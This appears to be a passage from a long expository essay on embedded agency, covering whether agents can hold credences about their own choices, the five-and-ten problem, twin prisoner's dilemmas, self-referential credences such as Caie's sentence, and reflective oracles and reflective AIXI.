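2. Her credence that she will take *a* equals the highest price she would pay for a bet that returns $1 if she takes it.
3. Taking *a* is up to her, so she can buy the bet and then make sure of winning it. Even at 99 cents she gains a cent. Her fair price is therefore the full dollar, and her credence is 1.
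4. She is now certain that she will not take *b*, so by the first premise *b* is not an option.
5. The same reasoning applies to every choice. The rational options would always be the only options, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out.

Levi avoids this conclusion by denying that she should have credences about her options. He does not say that such credences are incoherent. He thinks an agent may have them if she doesn't use them to calculate expected utilities, but that they are then useless to her deliberation.

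The second premise is the weakest. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), replies that offering someone a bet on her own act gives her a new reason to perform it, so the bet changes the credence it was supposed to measure. The decision theorist James Joyce objects that Levi has shown only what the agent believes once she has made up her mind, and that her credence may be anything between 0 and 1 while she is still weighing the options. Levi answers that his argument concerns the stage at which she knows enough about her options and values to apply the principles of choice.

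Rejecting the bets is not enough to answer the argument, because Frederic Schick gave a version without them in 1979. An agent who knows her options and preferences, and knows that she will choose the best option and carry it out, can work out what she will do. She doesn't need to believe that she is rational if she knows what rule she follows. Jeffrey accepted much the same conclusion for the moment of choice, but pointed out that an agent may be uncertain beforehand because she might still learn something that changes her preferences. In the morning, the traveller can have a credence of 0.4 that she will take the train, because she may hear by noon that the flight is cancelled.

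Spohn's own argument about betting is that the traveller's bets on her choice do not reveal any probability for it. Suppose she values money in the same units as her journey, so that the airport is worth 9 and the train 8. She will accept a bet that costs 2 and returns 4 if she takes the train, and then take the train, for a total of 10. She will decline a bet that costs 0.5 and returns 1, although the odds are the same, since the train would then be worth only 8.5. Rabinowicz replies that the argument would apply equally to what she does next week, and even people who share Spohn's view allow credences about future choices.

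Spohn also holds that an agent's probabilities for her acts play no role in her choice, because she picks the act she likes best however probable it is. The cancellation in Jeffrey's formula supports him up to a point. But Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) shows with a series of cases that an agent's credences about her acts are connected to her other credences. In one, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he is not allowed a credence about going to Iraq, he is not allowed one about his wife's worrying either. The ban also conflicts with conditioning. Someone who had a credence yesterday about which wine she would drink tonight would lose it when she began to deliberate and regain it when she stopped, without receiving any evidence.

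Hájek admits that his opponents could accept all these gaps, but for an embedded agent the gaps would be very large. A robot might know that its arm will move if and only if it decides to move it. While deciding, it would then have no credence about the position of its arm, the current in its motor or the cup in the arm's path, which are the facts it needs its model for.

Some of the disagreement is about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that Levi's thesis holds if "credence" means a disposition to bet, as it did for Frank Ramsey, and that a trivial extension of Ramsey's model makes the thesis false. The intuition behind the thesis may also concern the difference between predicting and deciding, rather than probability. In a case from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go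 for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go, but you have not decided to. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but it rests on your reasons for acting, while a prediction rests on evidence. If the two are this distinct, an agent could have both. Katia Vavova, replying to Hájek, thinks that they can still interfere with each other. A runner who intends to finish a marathon may have good evidence that she will give up, and it is hard to say what she should then believe.

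### The five-and-ten problem

Levi's argument does not settle what happens to an option once the agent is certain she will not take it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that wants as much money as possible and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own program and reasons about what that program will do.

Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 has become certain that it will take the $5. Its credence in taking the $10 is then zero, so the formula for the desirability of taking the $10 requires it to divide zero by zero. The probability axioms do not constrain the answer. If the agent assigns a low value, it takes the $5, as it was certain it would. Because it never sees what taking the $10 would have brought, it gets no evidence that the value was too low.

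A version that uses proofs instead of probabilities shows how the agent might become certain. The agent looks for a proof of a statement that gives the payoff of each act, then takes the act with the higher payoff. One such statement is "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of this and acted on it, it would take the five. The second half of the statement would then be true, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence with a false first part is true. So the agent can show that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. An agent whose search reaches this proof before the sensible one takes the five dollars.

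Joyce and Hájek both hold that an act can be an option even when its probability is zero. Joyce argues that an agent's certainty that she won't do something rests on her own decision, which she can revise, so the act is still available to her. Hájek thinks that someone who is certain to choose the red wine can still choose the white. Herrmann objects that they credit the agent with a power she is certain she will never use, which violates austerity. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, the desirability of an act with probability zero is undefined, and Herrmann accepts that such an act is not an option.

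His answer suits an agent that is certain because it has already compared its options. But the five-and-ten agent became certain without a sound comparison, and removing the ten from its options would make the mistake permanent. Joyce and Hájek keep the ten as an option, but the agent still needs a way to evaluate it.

An engineer could prevent zero probabilities by making the agent occasionally act at random. The conditional probabilities are then well defined, but they describe what happens when the agent performs the act at random. A self-driving car that changed lanes only when a random device triggered the change would learn that changing lanes is dangerous, because it would never have checked for other cars first.

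### Playing against a twin

When one probability distribution covers both an agent's acts and the rest of the world, an act can be evidence about things it does not cause. Hájek mentions a twin who faces the same decision as you and who you believe will choose the same way. Suppose the decision is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of you chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Your payoffs are as follows, and your twin's are symmetric.

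| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $300 | $0 |
| **You defect** | $400 | $100 |

You think there is a 90 per cent chance that your twin will do whatever you do. Jeffrey's formula gives

$$U(\text{cooperate}) = 0.9 \times 300 + 0.1 \times 0 = 270$$

$$U(\text{defect}) = 0.1 \times 400 + 0.9 \times 100 = 130$$

*Evidential decision theory* is the rule of choosing the act with the highest desirability. Here it recommends cooperating, as it would with these payoffs for any chance of a match above two in three.

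*Causal decision theory* is the rule that you should choose the act whose effects are best. Your twin's choice is not an effect of yours, so a causal theorist gives your twin's cooperation the same probability, q, in both calculations. Cooperating is then worth 300q dollars, and defecting is worth 400q + 100(1 − q), or 300q + 100, which is $100 more for any value of q.

Evidential theorists point out that people who cooperate with their twins tend to leave with more money. Causal theorists reply that those people were lucky to have twins who cooperated. They add that a friend who had already seen your twin's choice would want you to defect, whichever choice she saw, and that it would be odd to ignore advice you know she would give.

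An evidential theorist might also reach the causal answer by adopting Ellery Eells's proposal that a sophisticated agent takes her own beliefs and desires into account before she evaluates her acts. If the twins' choices match only because their beliefs and desires are similar, a twin who already knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the other twin's choice from making her own choice. This works less well for two copies of one program, because each copy may know all its beliefs and desires and still not know what it will choose until it finishes calculating. When it finds out, it also learns what the other copy chose.

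The Jeffrey–Bolker framework is compatible with causal as well as evidential decision theory. Joyce has formulated causal decision theory within it by adding a second kind of conditional probability, which represents what an act would cause. An agent's probability distribution determines the ordinary conditional probabilities, but the causal ones require additional information. An agent that has only a distribution over its whole history, as joint AIXI does, will therefore reason evidentially unless its designer adds that information.

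Causal theory also has trouble with austerity when the match is perfect. You are then certain that you will not defect while your twin cooperates, so an austere model leaves that combination out. The causal calculation still needs the combination's $400 payoff, because it varies your act while keeping your twin's fixed.

### What makes something an option

All these calculations assume a list of the agent's options. Jeffrey described an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases, but nothing in his theory determines which propositions those are. "I take the train" and "it will be sunny" both have a probability and a desirability, so the modeller has to add that the traveller controls only the first. Herrmann therefore concludes that Jeffrey's theory, although much better than Savage's, still falls short of richness.

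An agent can also be wrong about her own credences, utilities and available acts. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, observe that decision theories use the actual ones and do not require her to be certain what they are. In one of their cases, Jane has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain, but is only 50 per cent sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is *not* 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. By her own credences the bet is worth 50 cents, so she takes it, but she is certain to lose $1 because her credence is in fact 1/2.

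Isaacs and Levinstein propose that the theory should require Jane to act as if she were certain of her actual credences, utilities and options. She would then refuse the bet. The drawback is that the right choice can depend on facts about herself that she cannot know, although they argue that any decision theory is sometimes hard to follow for this reason. Their proposal also takes the set of available acts as given, so it does not explain what makes an act available.

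In Joyce's causal explanation, an agent controls an act if she is certain that deciding on it would cause her to do it. Herrmann looks for an explanation that uses only the agent's ordinary credences and desires, and proposes that she sees something as under her control when its probability rises and falls with its desirability as she learns things. Suppose a friend may phone to tell her that there is a picnic tomorrow. The news would make baking a cake more attractive, and it would also make her more confident that she will bake one. It would make sunshine more attractive too, but no more likely.

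For complete control over a list of options, he requires that for each option Aₙ there is something she might learn, Eₙ, such that

$$U(A_n \mid E_n) > U(A_m \mid E_n) \text{ for every other option } A_m, \qquad P(A_n \mid L(E_n)) = 1$$

where L(Eₙ) is the event that she learns Eₙ. She might also learn nothing new, which covers whatever she would do by default. And there must be nothing she could learn that would make an option the best without making her certain to take it. He distinguishes Eₙ from L(Eₙ) because a picnic that she never hears about doesn't lead her to bake. For a runner who can only *try* to finish a marathon, he replaces the certainty with a weaker condition, that learning Eₙ makes the option more probable than Eₙ alone does.

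This supplies much of what Jeffrey left out, and it lets an agent have credences about her acts throughout her deliberation. But it may pick out more than control. Suppose an assistant learns everything the agent learns and always does what she would most like him to do. Her credences about his acts would follow her desires perfectly, even if she had no influence over him. Herrmann leaves open whether his condition is sufficient, and notes that one could write it with causal probabilities instead. That would exclude the assistant, but it would also bring back the causal notions he hoped to avoid.

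Herrmann's account also has no moment at which the agent could really have done otherwise. Before she has all her information, she is uncertain what she will do, and afterwards only one act is left. Levi called a being that can predict its own choices a "rational automaton", as opposed to a rational agent. Herrmann accepts that his agent may be only a rational automaton, and he thinks that is enough. He also gives her unlimited powers of calculation, so she has a coherent credence in every proposition she can entertain, including every proposition about those credences.

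## Beliefs that change the facts they are about

An agent's credences are states of its brain or memory, so they can affect the world before the agent acts on them. In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves published a set of cases in which a person's credences influence the facts they are about. These cases are a problem for *probabilism*, the view that rational credences obey the probability axioms. A leading argument for probabilism compares an agent's credences with others it could have had, and assumes that the facts would have been the same either way.

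### Matching a chance that moves

Alice hopes for a promotion. Her boss is insecure and prefers people who lack confidence, and Alice cannot hide how confident she is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Suppose she knows this and notices that her credence is 0.2. Her chance is then 0.8, so her credence is too low. If she raises it to 0.8, her chance falls to 0.2. The only credence she can keep is 0.5.

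Let f(x) be the chance that results from having credence x. A credence x is stable if f(x) = x, which makes it a *fixed point* of f. Alice's case has exactly one. In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him so much that his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. Bob's evidence supports whatever he already believes, so it gives him no reason to prefer one credence to another.

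In *Self-Referential Probability*, the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore (2016) changes Alice's case so that no credence is stable. The boss now promotes Alice if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, so f(x) is 1 when x is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A continuous f would have a fixed point, because its graph would start on or above the diagonal y = x and end on or below it, and so would have to meet it somewhere. This f jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2 without meeting the diagonal. Campbell-Moore also discusses a yoga student who can do a handstand if and only if her credence that she can is at least 1/2, which makes 0 and 1 both stable.

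A stable credence can be inaccurate. The usual measure of inaccuracy is squared error, which is (1 − x)² for a credence x in something true and x² for a credence x in something false. Bob's expected squared error is x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x², which simplifies to x(1 − x). It is highest when x is 0.5 and zero when he is certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fall.

| Case | Chance that credence x produces | Stable credences | Credences with the lowest expected error |
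|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Greaves's version | 1 − x | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bob's leap | x | all | 0 and 1 |
| Alice, threshold version | 1 if x is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | none | 1/2 |
| Handstand | 0 if x is below 1/2, otherwise 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

In the threshold version, Alice can still have coherent credences if she is unsure what they are. Since she will get the promotion if and only if her credence in it is below 1/2, coherence requires her to be as confident of the promotion as she is that her credence in it is below 1/2. She could give both claims a credence of 0.3, but then her credence in the promotion is below 1/2, and she gives that fact a credence of only 0.3.

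Ignorance of this kind may be less harmful than it sounds. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* argues that even a person who is grossly ignorant of her own beliefs need not be exposed to a sure loss, as long as those beliefs are suitably linked to her beliefs about them. Jane, who was unsure of her credence in rain, lost a dollar on a bet about that credence. But the bet would have paid if her credence had been different, so from her own point of view she was not certain to lose.

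Andy Egan and Adam Elga proposed in 2005 that Alice should instead refuse to believe in the boss's rule. They held that a rational agent never learns that she is an "anti-expert", someone whose opinions go against the truth. This would be a strange requirement for an embedded agent with excellent evidence about the boss, because she would have to ignore that evidence just because of what it implies about her.

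### A false belief that improves accuracy elsewhere

In Greaves's best-known case, Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps. A child is playing on the grass in front of her, and ten more, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If q is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − q/2. Emily has to settle on credences about all eleven children.

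If she believes what she sees, q is 1 and each child in the summerhouse has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, that belief has a squared error of 1. But all ten children in the summerhouse will then come out, and she can be certain that they will, so her total squared error is only 1.

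With n children in the summerhouse, the lowest expected total she can achieve for a given q is

$$1 + \left(\frac{n}{4} - 1\right)(2q - q^2)$$

The quantity 2q − q² rises from 0 to 1 as q does. Emily therefore does best to deny what she sees if there are more than four children in the summerhouse, and to accept it if there are fewer. If there are exactly four, every value of q does equally well.

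Emily's case counts against the idea that rational credences are the ones that would make the agent most accurate. It does not count directly against the probability axioms, because both of her options are coherent. Critics call an offer like hers an "epistemic bribe". *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a norm that faces this objection, against the more popular rule that you should believe what is in fact true. Most philosophers in the debate think Emily would be irrational to accept the offer. If they are right, a theory that bases rational belief on accuracy needs a reason to disregard the accuracy she would gain.

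### Caie's sentence

The accuracy argument for probabilism, which James Joyce introduced in 1998, uses a principle from the theory of action. The principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* calls "Naive Dominance", is that you should not perform an act if another has greater utility in every possible state of the world. The argument replaces acts with sets of credences and utility with accuracy.

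Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 1 that it won't. Compare her total squared error with that of someone whose credences are 0.25 and 0.75:

| Credence in rain, credence in no rain | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1 (incoherent) | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25, 0.75 (coherent) | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whatever the weather. For every incoherent pair, some coherent pair is more accurate in both columns, and no other pair is more accurate than a coherent pair in both. The same holds for many other measures of accuracy.

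The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that this reasoning fails for statements about the agent's own credences. Let K be the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below one half", and suppose the agent again has a credence of 0.5 in K and 1 in its negation. K is then false, and her score is 0.25. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 score better in both columns of the table. But if she adopted them, K would become true, which would move her to the other column and worsen her score to 1.125.

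Caie therefore proposes to judge each set of credences only in the world that would exist if the agent had them. A coherent agent has credence x in K and 1 − x in its negation. If x is at least 1/2, K is false and the score is 2x². If x is below 1/2, K is true and the score is 2(1 − x)². The best (lowest) score for a coherent agent is 0.5, at x = 0.5. An agent that need not be coherent still has an error of at least 0.25 on K, but it can avoid any error on the negation by being certain of it. Credences of 0.5 in K and 1 in its negation give a total of 0.25, so by Caie's standard the agent ought to be incoherent. Campbell-Moore averages the two errors instead of adding them, which halves both totals but leaves their order the same.

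K is related to the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "this sentence is not true". If the liar is true, it is not true, and if it is not true, it is true. K is less troublesome in one respect, because it has a definite truth value as soon as the agent has a definite credence in it. But her credence can never agree with that truth value.

The betting argument for coherence also faces a problem. Suppose the agent will buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if K is true, at a price equal to her credence in K. If her credence is 0.4, K is true, so a bookmaker can buy the bet from her for 40 cents and collect a dollar. If it is 0.5, K is false, so he can sell her a worthless bet for 50 cents. Campbell-Moore shows that in such cases every set of credences is open to a Dutch book. Caie has also applied his criticism to a third argument, Bas van Fraassen's argument from *calibration*. Mahtani (2014)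 explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* that an agent is calibrated when her credence in claims of a certain type matches the proportion of them that are true.

Logicians can try to avoid these problems by banning sentences like K. They arrange languages in a hierarchy, where each language describes only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. Campbell-Moore objects that ordinary speech has no such levels, and that people can refer to their own credences by accident. In her example, Smith is running for prime minister and will win, but doesn't know it. He says he doesn't have high credence in anything that the man who will be prime minister says today, so his statement applies to itself.

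The ban also makes a language too weak for many ordinary purposes. An agent that reasons about probabilities should be able to say "every logical truth has probability 1", which is a claim about all sentences at once. A language that can express such claims and elementary arithmetic can also describe its own sentences, by assigning each one a number. The diagonal lemma then guarantees a sentence that is provably equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is below 1/2". An agent cannot reasonably refuse to believe this equivalence, as Alice perhaps could with her boss's rule, because it is a theorem of arithmetic. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) is one attempt at rules for credences in a language without levels.

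### What the replies give up

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's standard because it demands more than a departure from the probability axioms. Since a sentence can be about any feature of the agent's credences, someone can design one that makes very odd credences the best. Let D be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in D is above −0.1 and below 0.5. If the agent could have negative credences, she would do best with −0.1 in D and 1 in its negation, which would make D false and give her a score of 0.01. The ordinary accuracy argument excludes negative credences because 0 is more accurate than −0.1 whether or not the sentence is true, but Caie's standard provides no such reason to exclude them.

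Other sentences would require the agent to give different credences to logically equivalent statements, or to be wrong about her own credences. The second result is particularly awkward for Caie, since his pair for K at least preserves self-knowledge: the agent is correctly certain that her credence in K is not below 1/2. The best credences also depend on how one measures inaccuracy, whereas the ordinary argument for coherence works with many measures.

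Campbell-Moore proposes that an agent should assess other credences from the point of view of her current ones, rather than ask how accurate she would be if she changed them. Campbell-Moore also suggests that the agent should not bet according to her credences when they affect the bets. But an agent who follows the first proposal may keep credences that she could have improved on, and the second proposal weakens the connection between credence and betting that the Dutch book argument relies on.

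The first proposal also leaves K without a stable answer if the agent has precise credences and knows what they are. When her credence is 0.5, she knows that K is false, so a credence of 0 looks better. When it is 0, she knows that K is true, so 1 looks better, but 1 leads back to 0. Campbell-Moore finds stable states by letting the agent's opinion be less definite. For example, if a set of credences represents her opinion of K, the set containing just 0 and 1 is stable, because 0 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 0. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2015) develops a related theory in which some sentences have only a range of probabilities. That theory gives up part of the ordinary probability calculus, because "A or not A" need not have probability 1 when A is the liar sentence.

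Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reply to Greaves by distinguishing a state of belief from the act of adopting it. We judge acts by whether they bring the world into line with our aims, whereas a belief is supposed to fit the world as it is. They conclude that a theory of rational belief should compare states of belief without counting the effects of adopting them. Suppose Emily is certain that there is a child in front of her and has a credence of 0.5 that each of the other ten will come out. By her credences, this state has an expected error of 2.5. Being certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten will come out has an expected error of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. This comparison leaves out the effect of her denial on the children in the summerhouse, so she has no reason to accept the bribe.

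The same comparison restores the accuracy argument for coherence, because it varies the agent's credences while keeping her in one column of the table. But rational beliefs are then no longer the ones that would be most accurate. Emily follows the rule and expects an error of 2.5 when she could have had 1. Carr (2019) similarly concludes that, in the wider programme, accuracy supports coherence and conditioning only if the theory of rational belief is not consequentialist, meaning that it does not judge beliefs by their results. The rule also doesn't help Bob, because whatever credence he has in his success will look best to him. In the threshold version of Alice's case, no credence looks best to an agent who knows that she has it.

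In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) recommends that an agent suspend judgement about sentences like K. This would end the circle of revisions, but the puzzle may come back. An agent who suspends judgement has no credence in K at all, so she doesn't have one below 1/2, and K seems to be false. If she can work this out, she seems to have a reason to disbelieve K.

### Nearly exact self-knowledge

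Caie's second argument against coherence concerns self-knowledge and does not depend on measuring accuracy. Suppose an agent always knows exactly what her credences are. Let P stand for her credences, and Pr for the symbol for them in her own language. Under the principle of *introspection*, for any sentence φ, if P(φ) = x, then P(Pr(φ) = x) = 1.

This principle contradicts the probability axioms. If P(K) is below 1/2, the agent is certain that it is below 1/2. K is equivalent to that statement, so P(K) must be 1. If P(K) is at least 1/2, she is certain that it is at least 1/2, which means K is false, so P(K) must be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so a coherent agent whose language contains K cannot know all her own credences exactly, however much computing power she has.

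Campbell-Moore holds that the problem comes from how the principle is stated. She reformulates it with a truth predicate, so that it concerns which statements about probability are true. The reformulated principle is consistent with the probability axioms as long as the theory of truth handles the liar paradox consistently. This moves the difficulty into the theory of truth, where philosophers have worked out several proposals but have not agreed on one.

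Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz keep the axioms and weaken the principle. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), they require only that for any rational numbers a and b,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < \mathrm{Pr}(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

If the agent's credence in rain is 0.3, for instance, she must be certain that it lies between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within every other interval around 0.3, but she need not be certain that it is exactly 0.3. This small difference is enough to remove the contradiction.

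If P(K) were below 1/2, she would still be certain that it was, so P(K) would have to be 1. If P(K) were above 1/2, she would be certain of that, so P(K) would have to be 0. P(K) is therefore exactly 1/2. The agent is certain that her credence in K is within any given distance of 1/2, but she gives only probability 1/2 to its being below 1/2. This is the same as giving probability 1/2 to K, so no contradiction follows.

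The proof that a single set of credences can satisfy the principle for every sentence uses a fixed-point theorem. Let P be any coherent set of credences, even one that is wrong about itself. Let F(P) be the collection of all coherent sets of credences that describe P correctly in the approximate sense, which means that whenever P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the set gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. Any P that belongs to F(P) describes itself correctly and so satisfies the principle.

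K shows why such a P can exist even though the threshold version of Alice's case has no stable credence. If P(K) is 0.4, every member of F(P) gives K credence 1, and if P(K) is 0.6, every member gives it credence 0. Alice's rule makes the same jump. But when P(K) is exactly 1/2, members of F(P) can assign different probabilities to P(K) being above or below 1/2, so they can give K any credence from 0 to 1. This fills the gap in the graph with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

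The general theorem, which extends one by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani, guarantees a fixed point if each collection F(P) is non-empty and contains every mixture of its members, and if the graph of F contains its limit points. The condition on the graph depends on the strict inequalities. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does P′(φ) for any sufficiently similar P′. An exact statement such as "P(φ) = 0.3" can become false after an arbitrarily small change in P. Reflective oracles use a similar fixed point to let programs predict other programs that predict them.

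The agent is still wrong about some of her own credences, but only by arbitrarily small amounts. An example is the sentence G, "my credence in this sentence is below 1". If P(G), her credence in G, were below 1, she would be certain that it was. She would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction. So P(G) must be 1. She is therefore certain that her credence in G is below 1, which is false. She is also certain that it is above 0.99, 0.999, and every other fraction less than 1, so her error is smaller than any ordinary positive number.

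If the agent is certain that she is coherent, she also cannot be certain that she satisfies the principle. She is certain that her credence in G is below 1, so if she were certain that she satisfies the principle, she could conclude that she is certain of this. Since G is equivalent to the claim that her credence in G is below 1, she would then have to conclude that her credence in G is 1, which contradicts what she is already certain of. The proof also does not provide a way to compute suitable credences. It assumes an agent who already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. Logical induction drops this requirement and still gives a program fairly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities.

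## Worlds that contain reasoners as powerful as the agent

A fixed point can give a single agent nearly exact beliefs about its own credences. When two agents try to predict each other, each one's beliefs depend on the other's, and AIXI has no hypothesis for a world that contains a second AIXI.

AIXI's prior covers only environments that a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own choices cannot be approximated this way. To choose between two buttons, AIXI has to know which one has the higher expected reward. Suppose a program has shown that the left button is worth at least 0.6 and the right at least 0.5. Both bounds may still rise, so the program can never establish that the left button is better. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, even a version of AIXI that accepts a nearly optimal action cannot be approximated from below. So when two AIXIs interact, neither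 is covered by the other's prior, and the theorem on merging opinions does not apply to either. They might still predict each other well, but this is not guaranteed.

Adding hypotheses to the prior does not solve the problem. For any agent that predicts a sequence of bits, there is a world that outputs 1 if the agent gives 1 a probability below one half, and outputs 0 otherwise. The agent never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so its probability for the first n bits is at most 2^−n, which approaches zero as n grows. If the agent's prior gave this world a positive weight w, that probability could never fall below w, so the prior must give the world zero weight.

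If a program can compute the agent's predictions, another program can run a world that makes them wrong, so no computable agent has every computable world in its prior. The Solomonoff prior includes all of them, but no program can compute it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, a requirement that two agents in each other's environments cannot both meet.

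### Learning to predict a learner

Game theorists met this difficulty in the 1990s, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published a theorem (1993) about people who play the same game repeatedly. Each player knows her own payoffs and sees what the others did in earlier rounds, but does not know their strategies. She starts with a prior over those strategies, updates it by conditioning, and plays the best reply to her beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others, their play comes as close as you like to that of an approximate *Nash equilibrium*. In an approximate Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than some small amount ε by changing only her own strategy. In an exact one, ε is zero.

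The theorem needs a set of strategies that is large enough to be interesting and also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. In a small example from Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who was certain that the other would first defect in round 10 would do best to defect in round 9, which is also a strategy of this kind. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if they also consider "tit for tat", the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, the best reply to their beliefs may no longer be in the set.

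The players can't repair the set by adding missing strategies one at a time. If the first player's best reply is missing from the second player's prior and she adds it, her beliefs change, and her own best reply may become a strategy missing from the first player's prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concludes that the set has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best replies to beliefs about the strategies in it.

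Two results suggested that no large set could do this. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe both. John Nachbar's result concerns repeated games in which no act is best whatever the opponent does, and in which a player can secure more by seeing her opponent's act before she picks her own than by picking first. Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. A player whose choices are predictable will lose, so in the only equilibrium of a single round both players choose at random with equal probabilities. Nachbar proved that in repeated games of this kind, no set of strategies satisfies all of these conditions:

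- Each player learns to predict the other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, never lead out of the set.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic one that takes only acts to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Each player has a nearly best reply within the set.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young added small random amounts to the payoffs of matching pennies. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same value to her, and the random amounts give an exact tie probability zero, so the players do not randomize. But if they could predict each other's fixed choices, at least one of them would exploit the other. Foster and Young concluded that the players almost never learn to predict each other or reach an equilibrium.

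### How a reflective oracle works

If each player runs the other's program to see what it will do, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned from what Westley will expect him to think. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed that the programs instead consult a shared device, which can answer questions about programs that use that same device.

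A question consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p. It asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with a probability above p. Let O(T, x, p) be the probability that the oracle answers yes, and let λ with superscript O stand for the probabilities of T's outputs when T may consult O. For programs whose possible outputs are 0 and 1, O is a *reflective oracle* if for every T and x there is a number q such that

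$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - \lambda_T^O(0 \mid x), \qquad O(T,x,p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < q \\ 0 & \text{if } p > q \end{cases}$$

When p equals q, the oracle may answer yes with any probability. If T is certain to output 0 or 1, the two bounds on q are equal, and q is the true probability of a 1. If T might run forever without an output, the bounds differ, and the oracle's q can lie anywhere between them. The oracle therefore divides between 0 and 1 the probability that the Solomonoff prior loses to programs that stop producing output.

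In the earlier example, the world outputs 1 only if the agent gives 1 a probability below 1/2. Now the agent can query the oracle about the world, and the world can query it about the agent. If the agent's predictions are correct, q is both its credence in a 1 and the chance that the world outputs 1. The world queries whether q is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no.

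If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to say yes and the world would output 0, making q 0. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to say no and the world would output 1, making q 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may randomize. If it says yes with probability r, the world outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. This has to equal 1/2, so every reflective oracle must answer yes to this question with probability 1/2.

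The agent can estimate q by asking a series of questions. Suppose it asks whether q is above 1/2 and the coin toss gives yes. It then asks about 3/4, 5/8 and 9/16, and gets no each time. Its estimates approach 1/2, but no finite number of answers shows that q is exactly 1/2. The world cannot determine this either, so it cannot reliably do the opposite of what the agent expects.

The oracle restores consistency by changing the world as well as the agent's view of it. The original world was deterministic and contradicted the agent's prediction at every step. In the new world, the bits are fair coin tosses, which nobody could predict better than the agent does. Reflective oracles allow the prior to include worlds that get information about the agent through the oracle, just as the agent gets information about them. The prior still excludes a world that somehow reads the agent's exact credence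 and always does the opposite.

### What reflective agents can learn

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider every environment that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can generate. This class contains every computable environment. They prove that it also contains the Bayesian mixture over all its members and, for each environment, an optimal policy. An agent that maximizes expected reward under the mixture, known as *reflective AIXI*, can therefore appear in its own hypotheses, together with other agents like it.

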